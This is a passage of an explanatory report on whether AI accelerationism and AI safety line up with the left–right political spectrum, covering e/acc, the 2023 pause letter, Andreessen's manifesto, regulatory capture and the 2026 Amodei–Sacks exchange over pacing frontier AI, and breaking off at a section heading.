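# AI accelerationism, AI safety and the left–right political spectrum

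## The two camps, the spectrum, and what it would mean for them to match

AI accelerationism is the view that companies should develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can, with few legal restraints. Its opponents in the safety camp believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, so developers should test it, governments should regulate it, or both should slow it down. People in the United States often place accelerationists on the political right and the safety camp on the left. This pairing is plausible because the right has traditionally been friendlier to business and the left to regulation, but it may be false, or true of politicians and not of their voters.

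### The camps and their names

Accelerationists got their present name on Twitter. In May 2022 a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to a reception that The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes as part approval, part criticism and part bafflement. (Philosophers had used "accelerationism" earlier, in other senses.) The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and that supplied much of the safety-focused camp. Early proponents gave their reasons that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from thermodynamics: matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and replicate, evolution and intelligence continue the process, and capitalism continues it again by steering resources to whatever proves useful to civilisation. People should help this along. Regulators who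 try to direct it from above work, in the proponents' view, with models far too simple for the job, and the "anti-AGI factions of EA" would hold it back. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or beats people at most mental work.)

Safety-focused researchers had worried about catastrophe for years, but most people had not heard of them until the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March. The letter, which had 31,810 signers by the institute's count, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) listed Elon Musk among the signers and noted that the leaders of the companies furthest along in selling the technology, including OpenAI, Google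 and Microsoft, had not signed.

The labels hardened that November, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Eight hours after the firing, according to The Independent, a young entrepreneur wrote on X that "we really are at war now" and blamed "doomers", the accelerationists' insult for people who fear catastrophe. The British magazine Prospect explained the affair as what "appeared to be" a debate between doomers and accelerationists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had recently written a manifesto for the accelerationists. Neither camp has a membership list, and e/acc is especially loose. According to The Independent, its supporters care more about what they oppose than about agreeing with one another.

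### Critics who belong to neither camp

Some of the most heartfelt criticism of the pause letter came from researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploitative labour. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount, these critics thought the signers dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected what the industry was already doing to people. Outsiders easily miss this divide. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms before learning that the two communities "despise each other".

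In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one programmatic text from each of three groups: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for those who fear catastrophe, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute for critics of present harms. They found an "inherently left perspective" in the last of these, because of its concern with inequality and the redistribution of power, and they traced accelerationism to Silicon Valley's libertarian ethos. They described the text on catastrophe instead as technocratic, centralising, and preoccupied with survival and a global "off switch". One text per group is thin evidence, but it suggests that observers who count left-wing criticism of AI as "safety" could think the safety-focused camp more left-wing than it is.

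Even three groups may be too few. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, writes that the battle "is not a clash between two opposing sides". Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six: the Tech Right (technology investors and founders allied with the Republican Party), AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists from Donald Trump's base, and Pragmatists. Her AI Populists care mainly about who holds power over the technology and have no particular forecast of what it will do. Gage also writes that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction, bias and discrimination to another, the protection of children to MAGA voters, and, to the Tech Right, a pretext for large companies to obtain rules that shut out their rivals. A poll question that uses the word "safety" therefore measures several things at once.

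### Three meanings of left and right

The economic left–right scale runs from state intervention and redistribution on the left to freer markets on the right. Proposals to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds belong on this scale, as do proposals to repeal the rules those companies work under.

Political scientists measure the social scale separately from the economic one. It runs from personal freedom at the libertarian end to order and obedience at the authoritarian end. Someone who wants the state to keep chatbots away from children may favour low or high taxes. A libertarian who opposes both AI regulation and police use of facial recognition is on the economic right but far from the authoritarian end, while many conservatives also oppose AI regulation but accept police use of the technology. People who call accelerationism "right-wing" usually mean its economics, so the label does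 not imply that accelerationists are conservative about family, religion or immigration.

In America, "left" and "right" also often mean Democrats and Republicans, whatever those parties stand for at the time. Their positions can change. Richard Nixon, a Republican president, imposed wage and price controls in 1971, a very clear case of economic intervention, and Republican voters who had opposed such controls came to support them. Britain and Germany don't have these parties, so a comparison across countries has to use the economic and social scales or match parties that are only roughly alike.

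### One mapping, three claims

Some people do place accelerationists on the right and safety advocates on the left. *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), a February column, reports that David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, grouped Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, with "committed leftists" and "doomers". The leftist label had some basis, since Amodei had given money to liberal causes and criticised Trump in public. But the column calls this an "inapt but mandatory American partisan frame", in which Amodei stands for liberalism and Musk, who had signed the pause letter less than three years earlier, stands for the "MAGA accelerationists".

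The mapping has adherents outside the White House too. Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, writing in The American Conservative, saw "a developing right-wing consensus" that "AI doomerism" is "dumb if not dastardly". Day rejects the consensus and reports that the magazine's own staff disagree about AI, yet the title concedes the worry to the left. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Many anti-AI arguments are conservative arguments*, makes a similar concession: "Most anti-AI rhetoric is left-wing coded." Goedecke finds this odd, because the arguments themselves are mostly of a kind that conservatives have made in the past. (He is writing about hostility to AI in general, much of which has nothing to do with catastrophe.)

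These writers are not all asserting the same thing. The mapping contains at least three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The *claim of logic* is that views on markets and government imply views on AI. On this view, to be consistent, anyone who trusts markets and distrusts the state should want AI developed quickly and with few rules, and anyone who wants the state to restrain business should want AI restrained. This claim has to be tested by argument, not polls. In its strict form, a single coherent free-marketeer who wants AI slowed is enough to refute it. A weaker form, that free-market views merely make speed more attractive, is harder to refute but less informative.

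The *claim of correlation* is that people do line up this way. It has to specify which people, because the two camps consist of a few thousand unusual individuals, many of them in technology or academic research, whose politics may look nothing like the public's. If most safety researchers vote for the left, that supports the mapping only if accelerationists are less likely to do so. If both camps lean left, as highly educated people in coastal American cities tend to, the lean reflects where they were recruited and has very little to do with AI.

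The *claim about parties* is that one party stands for speed and the other for safety. The evidence for it comes from votes, platforms and campaign money. Of the three claims, it is the easiest to overstate by generalizing from a few famous people. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the alarm in Washington "had gone bipartisan" by the next afternoon.

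Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Party leaders might divide over AI because of who funds them, while their voters all want much the same thing. Voters might divide because their leaders did, even if views on AI have no logical connection to views on taxes. Or the connection might be sound but hardly anyone follows it, since most people do not derive their opinions from first principles.

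### Pace, rules and the rule-maker

Wanting to slow AI down and wanting to regulate it are separate opinions, though survey writers and commentators often treat them as one. The signers of the pause letter first asked labs to pause voluntarily, publicly and verifiably, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. They separately asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large computing facilities, audits, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Someone who wants rapid progress under strict liability could support these measures but reject the pause, and someone who supports a voluntary pause could want no new agency. The proposed pause was also narrower than critics often suggested. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not seek to halt AI research in general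 or products already on the market.

Few surveys ask about pace alone. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon but not at top speed, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Three quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually", though there were only about ten of them. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, more than a quarter of them must have both wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible and agreed that catastrophic risks should concern researchers. Only one in ten of the experts Field approached replied, so the percentages may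 not hold for the profession, but the overlap is still too large to fit a picture of two entirely separate camps.

Support for AI regulation can also depend on trust in the regulator. When Congress first discussed a federal agency for AI, Lawfare found that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren both preferred to give existing agencies more resources. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, liked the general idea of a body to govern AI but distrusted one that would issue licences, because large companies could capture it and use it to keep out competitors. His objection has nothing to do with whether AI is moving too fast. A voter may likewise want strict rules but dread the current president writing them, and a pollster who asks only "should the government regulate AI?" will not learn which of these concerns decided the voter's answer.

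### A stable link or an accident

The usual measure of how the parties differ on a survey question is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between their supporters. If 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans wanted slower AI development, the gap would be ten points in the direction the mapping predicts, but most Republicans would still be on the "left-wing" side of the question. A partisan gap can therefore exist even when most supporters of both parties agree.

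A gap may also be temporary. In this report, the link between politics and AI views is *stable* if it keeps the same direction across years, countries and changes of government, and an *accident* if it disappears or reverses when the year, country or government changes. An accidental link can still be large and matter a great deal while it lasts.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues showed how easily a chance partisan split can be mistaken for a principled one. In two experiments, they asked 4,581 Democrats and Republicans about matters on which the parties had little settled opinion, such as robot lawyers. For the simpler experiment, they randomly divided participants into ten separate "worlds" and gave them 20 statements. In eight worlds, participants could see which party's earlier respondents had been more likely to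 agree with each statement. In the two worlds without that information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. In the other eight they split, but 13 of the 20 statements appealed more to Democrats in some worlds and more to Republicans in others. In one world, for example, Democrats favoured robot lawyers and Republicans opposed them. The first ten people to respond largely set the direction. Their partisan split correlated at 0.67 with the split among everyone who came after, whereas the split in the two uninfluenced worlds correlated at only 0.18 with the outcome.

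AI policy in 2022 resembled those statements fairly closely because it was unfamiliar, technical and had no party line. On such issues people lean on party cues, the signals from leaders that followers use to form an opinion, and a few prominent early movers such as Musk, Sacks or Andreessen could have tipped the parties one way when they might have gone the other. The experiment does not prove that this happened. Macy and colleagues chose statements on which people lacked prior opinions, but still found that a statement's intrinsic appeal to one party could bias the outcome. If restraint on AI companies appeals more to people who already like regulation, the parties were more likely from the start to line up one way than the other.

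The mechanism may also weaken once people have formed their own opinions. garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that when a partisan politician takes up an already popular cause, the politician benefits and the cause does not suffer. The post, on LessWrong, a forum popular with the safety-focused camp, draws its examples from tariffs, border policy and surveillance cameras, so the argument applies to AI only by analogy. Still, it gives a reason to expect party cues to matter less as people become more familiar with AI.

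Changes of government are the hardest part of the test for American data. A Republican has been president since January 2025, so a Democrat who told a pollster in 2026 that AI needed tighter control may have feared AI, or may have been reacting to an administration friendly to the industry. Answers from the Biden years and from other countries help to separate the two motives.

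## The argument from free markets and big government

Anyone who thinks that views on markets and government imply views on AI needs an argument, and the usual one has three premises:

1. Slowing AI down takes state coercion.
2. The right opposes state intervention in markets, and the left favours it.
3. People apply their general view of the state to AI.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite support the conclusion that the right should want faster AI development and the left slower. Someone who refuses to let the state slow AI accepts whatever pace companies choose, which might be moderate. Someone who favors state intervention still needs a reason to use it to slow AI, since governments can also fund a technology to speed it up.

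### Andreessen's case for the market

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) starts from the claim that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He reasons that populations are shrinking across the developed world and natural resources are limited, so lasting growth must come from technology.

Andreessen draws on the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek to answer the question of who should steer technology. Hayek argued that the information an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little about local needs and costs. No central planner can collect it all, but prices summarise it. When a good becomes scarce, its price rises, and producers make more of it without orders from anyone. Andreessen also cites the libertarian economist David Friedman's point that people do things for one another out of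 love, for money or under force. He concludes that a large economy has to run on money, because love doesn't extend to strangers and force has failed.

Andreessen then applies this to AI, which he expects to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes central planning and the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. He blames that principle for the West's failure to build more nuclear power.

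Hayek's point applies fairly well to AI. An agency that set the pace of research would have to know in advance which projects will turn out dangerous and which will cure diseases, and nobody knows that. But the point has less force against a narrow rule, such as a ban on releasing models that help people make a pathogen. To enforce such a rule, officials need a good test for one kind of danger, but they don't need to know what people across the whole economy want.

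Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and writes that some of its followers are left-wing and some right-wing. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, reads the manifesto as a religious creed more than a political programme, and counts 113 uses of "we believe". Most of the economists among Andreessen's "patron saints" defended free markets, including Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman. But the list also includes Bertrand Russell, a socialist, and Brad DeLong, who worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury. Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, although he rejects a universal basic income. His economics lean clearly to the right, but he addresses his argument to anyone who wants material abundance.

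### Rules that only large firms can afford

Andreessen's other argument does not depend on optimism about AI. Its basis is a theory that the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many scholars had previously assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Governments can also use regulation to keep out competitors, and established firms have the most reason to lobby for that. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

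Fixed costs are the simplest way for regulation to favour large companies. If a law made every AI developer spend $20 million a year on audits and compliance staff, the expense would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but half from a start-up with $40 million. The large company might gladly accept the expense, and even lobby for the law, if it kept start-ups out of the market.

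In a June 2023 essay published by his investment firm, a16z, Andreessen applied an economists' story about American Prohibition to AI. "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while "bootleggers" wanted the ban because it would send drinkers to them. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that small competitors cannot meet. The bootleggers can benefit from the Baptists' work even if the two groups never conspire.

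The free-market R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that regulatory capture happens because lawmakers facing public anxiety want rules but lack the expertise to write them, so they ask the companies they mean to regulate. A writer in the libertarian magazine *Reason* sees the same danger in regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test new AI products together with officials. Each company can see what its competitors are developing while the government looks on, and the group may come to behave like a cartel.

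Andreessen also says he has heard the plan from the government itself. Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* includes a clip in which he describes being warned off AI start-ups under the Biden administration. He says he was told that two or three big companies would work closely with the government, inside what he calls a "government cocoon" that protected them from competition. He says he is paraphrasing, and as an investor in start-ups he has an interest in the matter, but his account helps explain why investors like him associate "safety" with a closed market.

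The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine who wrote a rule, but a poor guide to how fast AI should develop, because the "Baptists" who sincerely support regulation may be right about the danger even when the "bootleggers" profit from it. Concern about capture is also not limited to the right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of safety plans made by companies, and notes that Anthropic, which wants the industry to slow down, is currently winning the race. But Karpf thinks a contest between a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf therefore wants rules that the companies do not control, whereas Andreessen's similar distrust leads him to want fewer rules.

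### Slowing down without a regulator

Companies can choose to slow down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March but still helped to lead the president's council on science and technology, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves the frontier and were free to slow down. He wrote that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks objected only to what he thought the companies wanted in return: a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and a government approval process that would supersede product liability.

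Liability law can also slow AI development without a regulator. If a product injures people, they can sue its maker, and a maker who expects lawsuits has a reason to test more and release later. This is still a form of coercion, since courts are part of the state and can seize a company's money, but no official decides beforehand what anyone may build. Sacks argues that liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, so he evidently does not believe that slowing AI requires a government agency. He also doubts that much slowing is necessary. In the interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, published the same month, he suggested that the fears were overblown and were "becoming a panic".

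Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models.

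A supporter of free markets can defend the premise by pointing to competition. A company that pauses while its rivals race falls behind, and if its rivals pause, it can take the lead by racing. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a pause that everyone kept. Andreessen's belief that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels" also supports the premise, since an agreement to slow down differs from a cartel only in its motive, and its members would be tempted to cheat. A lasting, industry-wide slowdown probably does need the state to enforce it, or at least to let competitors agree on one.

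Amodei accepts this reasoning. According to Lotz, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants AI slowed but insists that companies cannot do it alone, while the man who opposes regulation tells them to go ahead. The premise is false for a short delay at one company but close to true for a long delay at all of them.

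### Governments that speed AI up

The American government has used a good deal of power to promote AI. This conflicts with the argument that if slowing AI takes state power, speeding it up should mean leaving companies alone.

One example is preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state AI laws. In 2025, its supporters in Congress tried to block state regulation without replacing it with federal rules. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Preemption frees companies from rules, but it moves power from the states to Washington, which American conservatives have traditionally disliked.

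A July 2025 order also directed federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. Andreessen also makes an exception to his dislike of planning. In the manifesto he endorses Richard Nixon's Project Independence, which he says called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000.

Export controls are the clearest case. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, which directly restricts trade between willing buyers and sellers. The controls slow AI development in one country so that others can stay ahead of it. Many safety advocates support them as well. Amodei wants the United States to maintain its controls on chip exports while it negotiates with China about safety, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei backs for this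 purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are woefully inadequate, also supports all three.

Free-market advocates reply that these policies mostly reduce government's role or carry out its proper duties. A single federal law that cancels fifty sets of state rules may leave less regulation overall. Faster permits remove an obstacle that government created. Export controls are part of national defence, which nearly all free-market advocates leave to government.

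That reply works best for permits, though it does not cover free land. It is fair for preemption if one cares about the total amount of regulation and not about which level of government imposes it. Using it to defend export controls means accepting that national security can justify a ban on selling a chip. The free-marketeer then needs a reason other than "the state should stay out of AI" for why national security could never justify a ban on training a dangerous model with that chip at home.

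### What the right and the left want from the state

Most conservatives have always wanted a strong state in some areas, and they tend to support large armed forces, strict border control and drug laws. In 2023 Texas, under a Republican government, passed a law requiring pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages, and all six Supreme Court justices appointed by Republican presidents voted to uphold it in 2025. A conservative who thinks that AI corrupts children or insults human dignity can call for limits on AI on the same grounds.

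People on the left who favour government intervention can want it for different purposes. American liberals who have adopted the slogan "abundance" want government to deliver housing, clean energy and scientific research faster, and they blame much of the delay on rules that their own side wrote. Someone with those views could want public money for AI research and quick permits for the power stations that supply it.

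Defenders of the argument can answer that it was only about economics. On this view, the Texas law belongs on the social scale, and abundance liberals sound like free-marketeers when they complain about permits. Hayek would have agreed at least about conservatives, whom he criticised in "Why I Am Not a Conservative" for distrusting the new and being too fond of authority. The narrower premise, that people on the economic right oppose intervention in markets, is true almost by definition, but it now covers only part of what Americans call the right. It leaves out religious conservatives and nationalists, who vote for the same party as Andreessen and may not object to stopping a technology they dislike.

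### Catastrophe as an external cost

A person can distrust the state in economic matters without wanting AI left alone, because free-market economics itself explains when markets fail. A factory that poisons a river harms people who never did business with it. Economists call this harm an external cost, and a company that does not have to pay for it will produce too much. A disaster caused by AI would be an enormous external cost.

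A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement. A company expects $100 billion in profit from a new model that has some chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. If the damage occurs, the courts can recover at most $200 billion, which is all the company owns. The company therefore gains on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 50%, where the expected payout equals the profit.

The calculation is different for society. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everybody else. If $100 billion is 2% of the model's value, the total is $5 trillion. The gamble then benefits society as a whole as long as the chance of disaster is below 10%. If the chance is between 10% and 50%, the company would build a model that does more harm than good on average, and liability law would not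 stop it.

A committed free-marketeer and a socialist can both accept this arithmetic. Whether they agree on stopping the model depends on how likely they think disaster is and how much damage they expect. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand will see delay as the greater harm, while someone who puts it at one in five will want the model stopped. If the damage is human extinction, $50 trillion is far too low an estimate, since it is less than half of what the world produces in a year, and a much smaller chance would justify stopping.

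Several of Andreessen's "patron saints" allowed this kind of exception. Adam Smith admitted that the banking rules he favoured restricted liberty, but he supported them anyway and compared them to laws that make builders put up walls to keep fire from spreading. Hayek thought restrictions on the use of poisonous substances were compatible with a competitive economy. Milton Friedman accepted external costs, which he called "neighbourhood effects", as a possible reason for government to act. Even a libertarian who wants the state only to protect people from violence could count a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen as a threat the state should address.

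Supporters of free markets reply that fires and poisons are known dangers, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Officials who overestimate the risk will suppress treatments and inventions, and those losses are easy to miss because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. A government strong enough to stop AI research anywhere could also abuse that power. These objections are serious, but they depend on how likely a disaster is and how far officials can be trusted with emergency powers. Believing that markets allocate goods better than planners do doesn't settle either question.

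### Amodei's outline and Sacks's reply

The two arguments clashed directly at the end of November 2026, when Amodei published the follow-up to his September essay, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report its strictest provisions. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training runs or releases. Amodei explained to them that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

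He does not fit the description of an enemy of markets well. In the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also explains Anthropic's strategy in market terms that Andreessen could have used. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. But he thinks competition also pushes companies to cut corners, and that this now requires a law.

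Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, and that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, also reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic, though OpenAI's founders had published their own call for shared limits on the same day.

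How far Sacks is right depends mostly on which companies the law would cover. His criticism dates from October, when an earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked. The draft classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) as a frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times more. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will cross a fixed threshold. This is a good free-market objection, and Amodei partly makes it himself in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A legislature that is slow to revise its laws should be careful about putting a fixed compute threshold in them.

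But a higher threshold, or one that rose each year, would answer much of Sacks's complaint and still let the government block a dangerous training run. He conceded in October, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Raising the threshold would sacrifice some safety, because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

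The October draft gives better evidence of capture than the November outline, and the evidence comes from the safety-focused camp. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found that evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. The court would have had to weigh the harm to the developer, and would not have had to defer to the department's judgement. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Hashim thought it arguably made blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today, and that Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was on the defensive, and its head of federal affairs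 promised to revise the language on preemption.

That draft seems to fit Stigler's account of an industry shaping its own rules. But Hashim describes companies pushing for weaker controls out of self-interest, while Sacks was warning about controls that went too far. Both could be right, because a law can be easy for the company that wrote it to meet and still be expensive for smaller companies.

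The November outline is harder to explain as self-interest alone. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A wait before using a new model to build its successor would hold back the leading companies most, because they have the most powerful models to use. It might still benefit a company in the lead if it stopped rivals from overtaking. An outline also burdens Anthropic much less than a statute would, so the text that its lobbyists support in Congress will be better evidence of its motives than the essay.

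Sacks and Amodei are closer on liability than the exchange suggests, since both want courts to hold developers responsible for harm. Sacks thinks that is enough, while Amodei also wants regulation. Mowshowitz sides with Amodei because a company's incentives differ from the public's, as illustrated by the gap between 10% and 50% in the example above.

### How much of the argument survives

In its strict form the argument fails, because a person can consistently believe in free markets, think that advanced AI has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe, and want it stopped. A person can also consistently support a large welfare state and want rapid AI development to pay for it.

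A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. People who distrust government usually want more proof of danger before it acts, so when the evidence is as uncertain as it is for AI, more of them will oppose regulation. They will be especially suspicious of licences, new agencies and any rule that a large company helped to write. This distrust gives the economic right a reason to resist the remedies that the safety-focused camp favours, but much less reason to want AI built as fast as possible. Sacks, who told the two leading labs to slow down if they wished, did not claim otherwise.

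## Left-wing and right-wing versions of each camp

Both camps include people from the left and the right, as we would expect if views on markets don't settle how fast AI should be developed. Accelerationism had supporters on both sides before the argument about AI began.

### Speeding up, from the far right to the socialist left

The wish to speed up capitalism has a left-wing precedent. In 1848 Karl Marx told an audience in Brussels that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the revolution. The critic Benjamin Noys supplied the name "accelerationism" in a 2010 book. He meant it as a criticism, according to *A Marxist heresy?*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy.

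Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s, gave accelerationism its right-wing form. He doesn't want anyone to manage the process. He argues that capital drives its own growth, as profits pay for better machines that earn more profits, while governments and moral scruples mostly get in the way. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, sums up the programme as removing the guardrails of liberal democracy so that capitalism can advance "unimpeded by humanistic concerns". Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, warns that anyone still making up their mind about accelerationism had "better do so quickly", and sees "no distinction to be made between the destruction of capitalism and its intensification".

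Land does not expect people to benefit. In *Meltdown*, from the 1990s, he predicted that nothing human would make it out of the near future. His later politics, above all in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), put him on the far right. That text attacks democracy and became a founding text of neoreaction, a movement that wants states to run like companies. Land's work offers very little to conservatives who care about family, church and nation.

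In 2013 two left-wing theorists, Williams and Srnicek, tried to claim the word "accelerationism" for the left. Their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* starts from climate breakdown and calls for a modernity that neoliberalism, the free-market order of recent decades, is "inherently unable to generate". They argue that capitalism holds technology back by using ingenuity to make slightly better gadgets when it could be shortening the working week. They think Land mistakes speed for progress, and they want to speed up science and automation under democratic planning, for the benefit of everyone who now has to work for a living.

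*Critique of Accelerationism* describes Williams and Srnicek's plan as "repurposing" the material infrastructure of capitalism, and contrasts it with the Italian theorist Franco Berardi's view that acceleration only adds to the power of capital. Berardi's objection applies rather well to AI. A handful of companies own most of the infrastructure, and a movement that speeds them up before it has any control over them mainly helps their owners. Williams and Srnicek were not writing about those companies, and their manifesto shows only that support for acceleration can have socialist grounds. They would not count as accelerationists in today's AI debate, where the word implies few legal restraints, because they want planners in charge.

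Effective accelerationism borrows some of Land's vocabulary but is far more cheerful. Beff Jezos, whom Forbes identified in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with another pseudonymous author, bayeslord. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post about the physics behind the movement, quotes their aim of hastening the "technocapital singularity", the limit toward which technology and markets are supposedly heading together. Entrepreneurs and engineers would do most of the work, and it would benefit civilisation in the widest sense, which Jezos measures by how much free energy it can find and use.

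Effective accelerationism (e/acc) does not require future civilisation to be human. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the view that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" is counterproductive. Some people fear that our successors might be "zombies", intelligent but with no inner experience. The post quotes the reply that nobody needs to worry about creating such beings because evolution would put them at a disadvantage. That reply rests on a guess, since nobody knows whether consciousness would help a machine to compete. Economically, e/acc is on the right, and the sympathetic *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes its "radically libertarian slant". But its indifference to the human form would appal most religious conservatives.

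Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. He objected to speeding up everything, because some inventions help attackers more than defenders. He wanted to speed up those that help defenders, such as vaccines, air filters against airborne disease, software that is harder to break into, and tools for checking claims online. He called this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Open-source developers, companies and public funders would build these things, and people would be protected without having to trust a single government or company.

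Wanting protection without a central protector is a libertarian instinct. Yet in a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin proposed legal liability for AI and, in case that was too weak, a worldwide ability to cut available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Much of the safety-focused camp asks for less than this. Buterin was also the Future of Life Institute's largest donor, through a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency. He belongs in both camps without contradiction because he wants different technologies to move at different speeds.

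### A fear that began among enthusiasts

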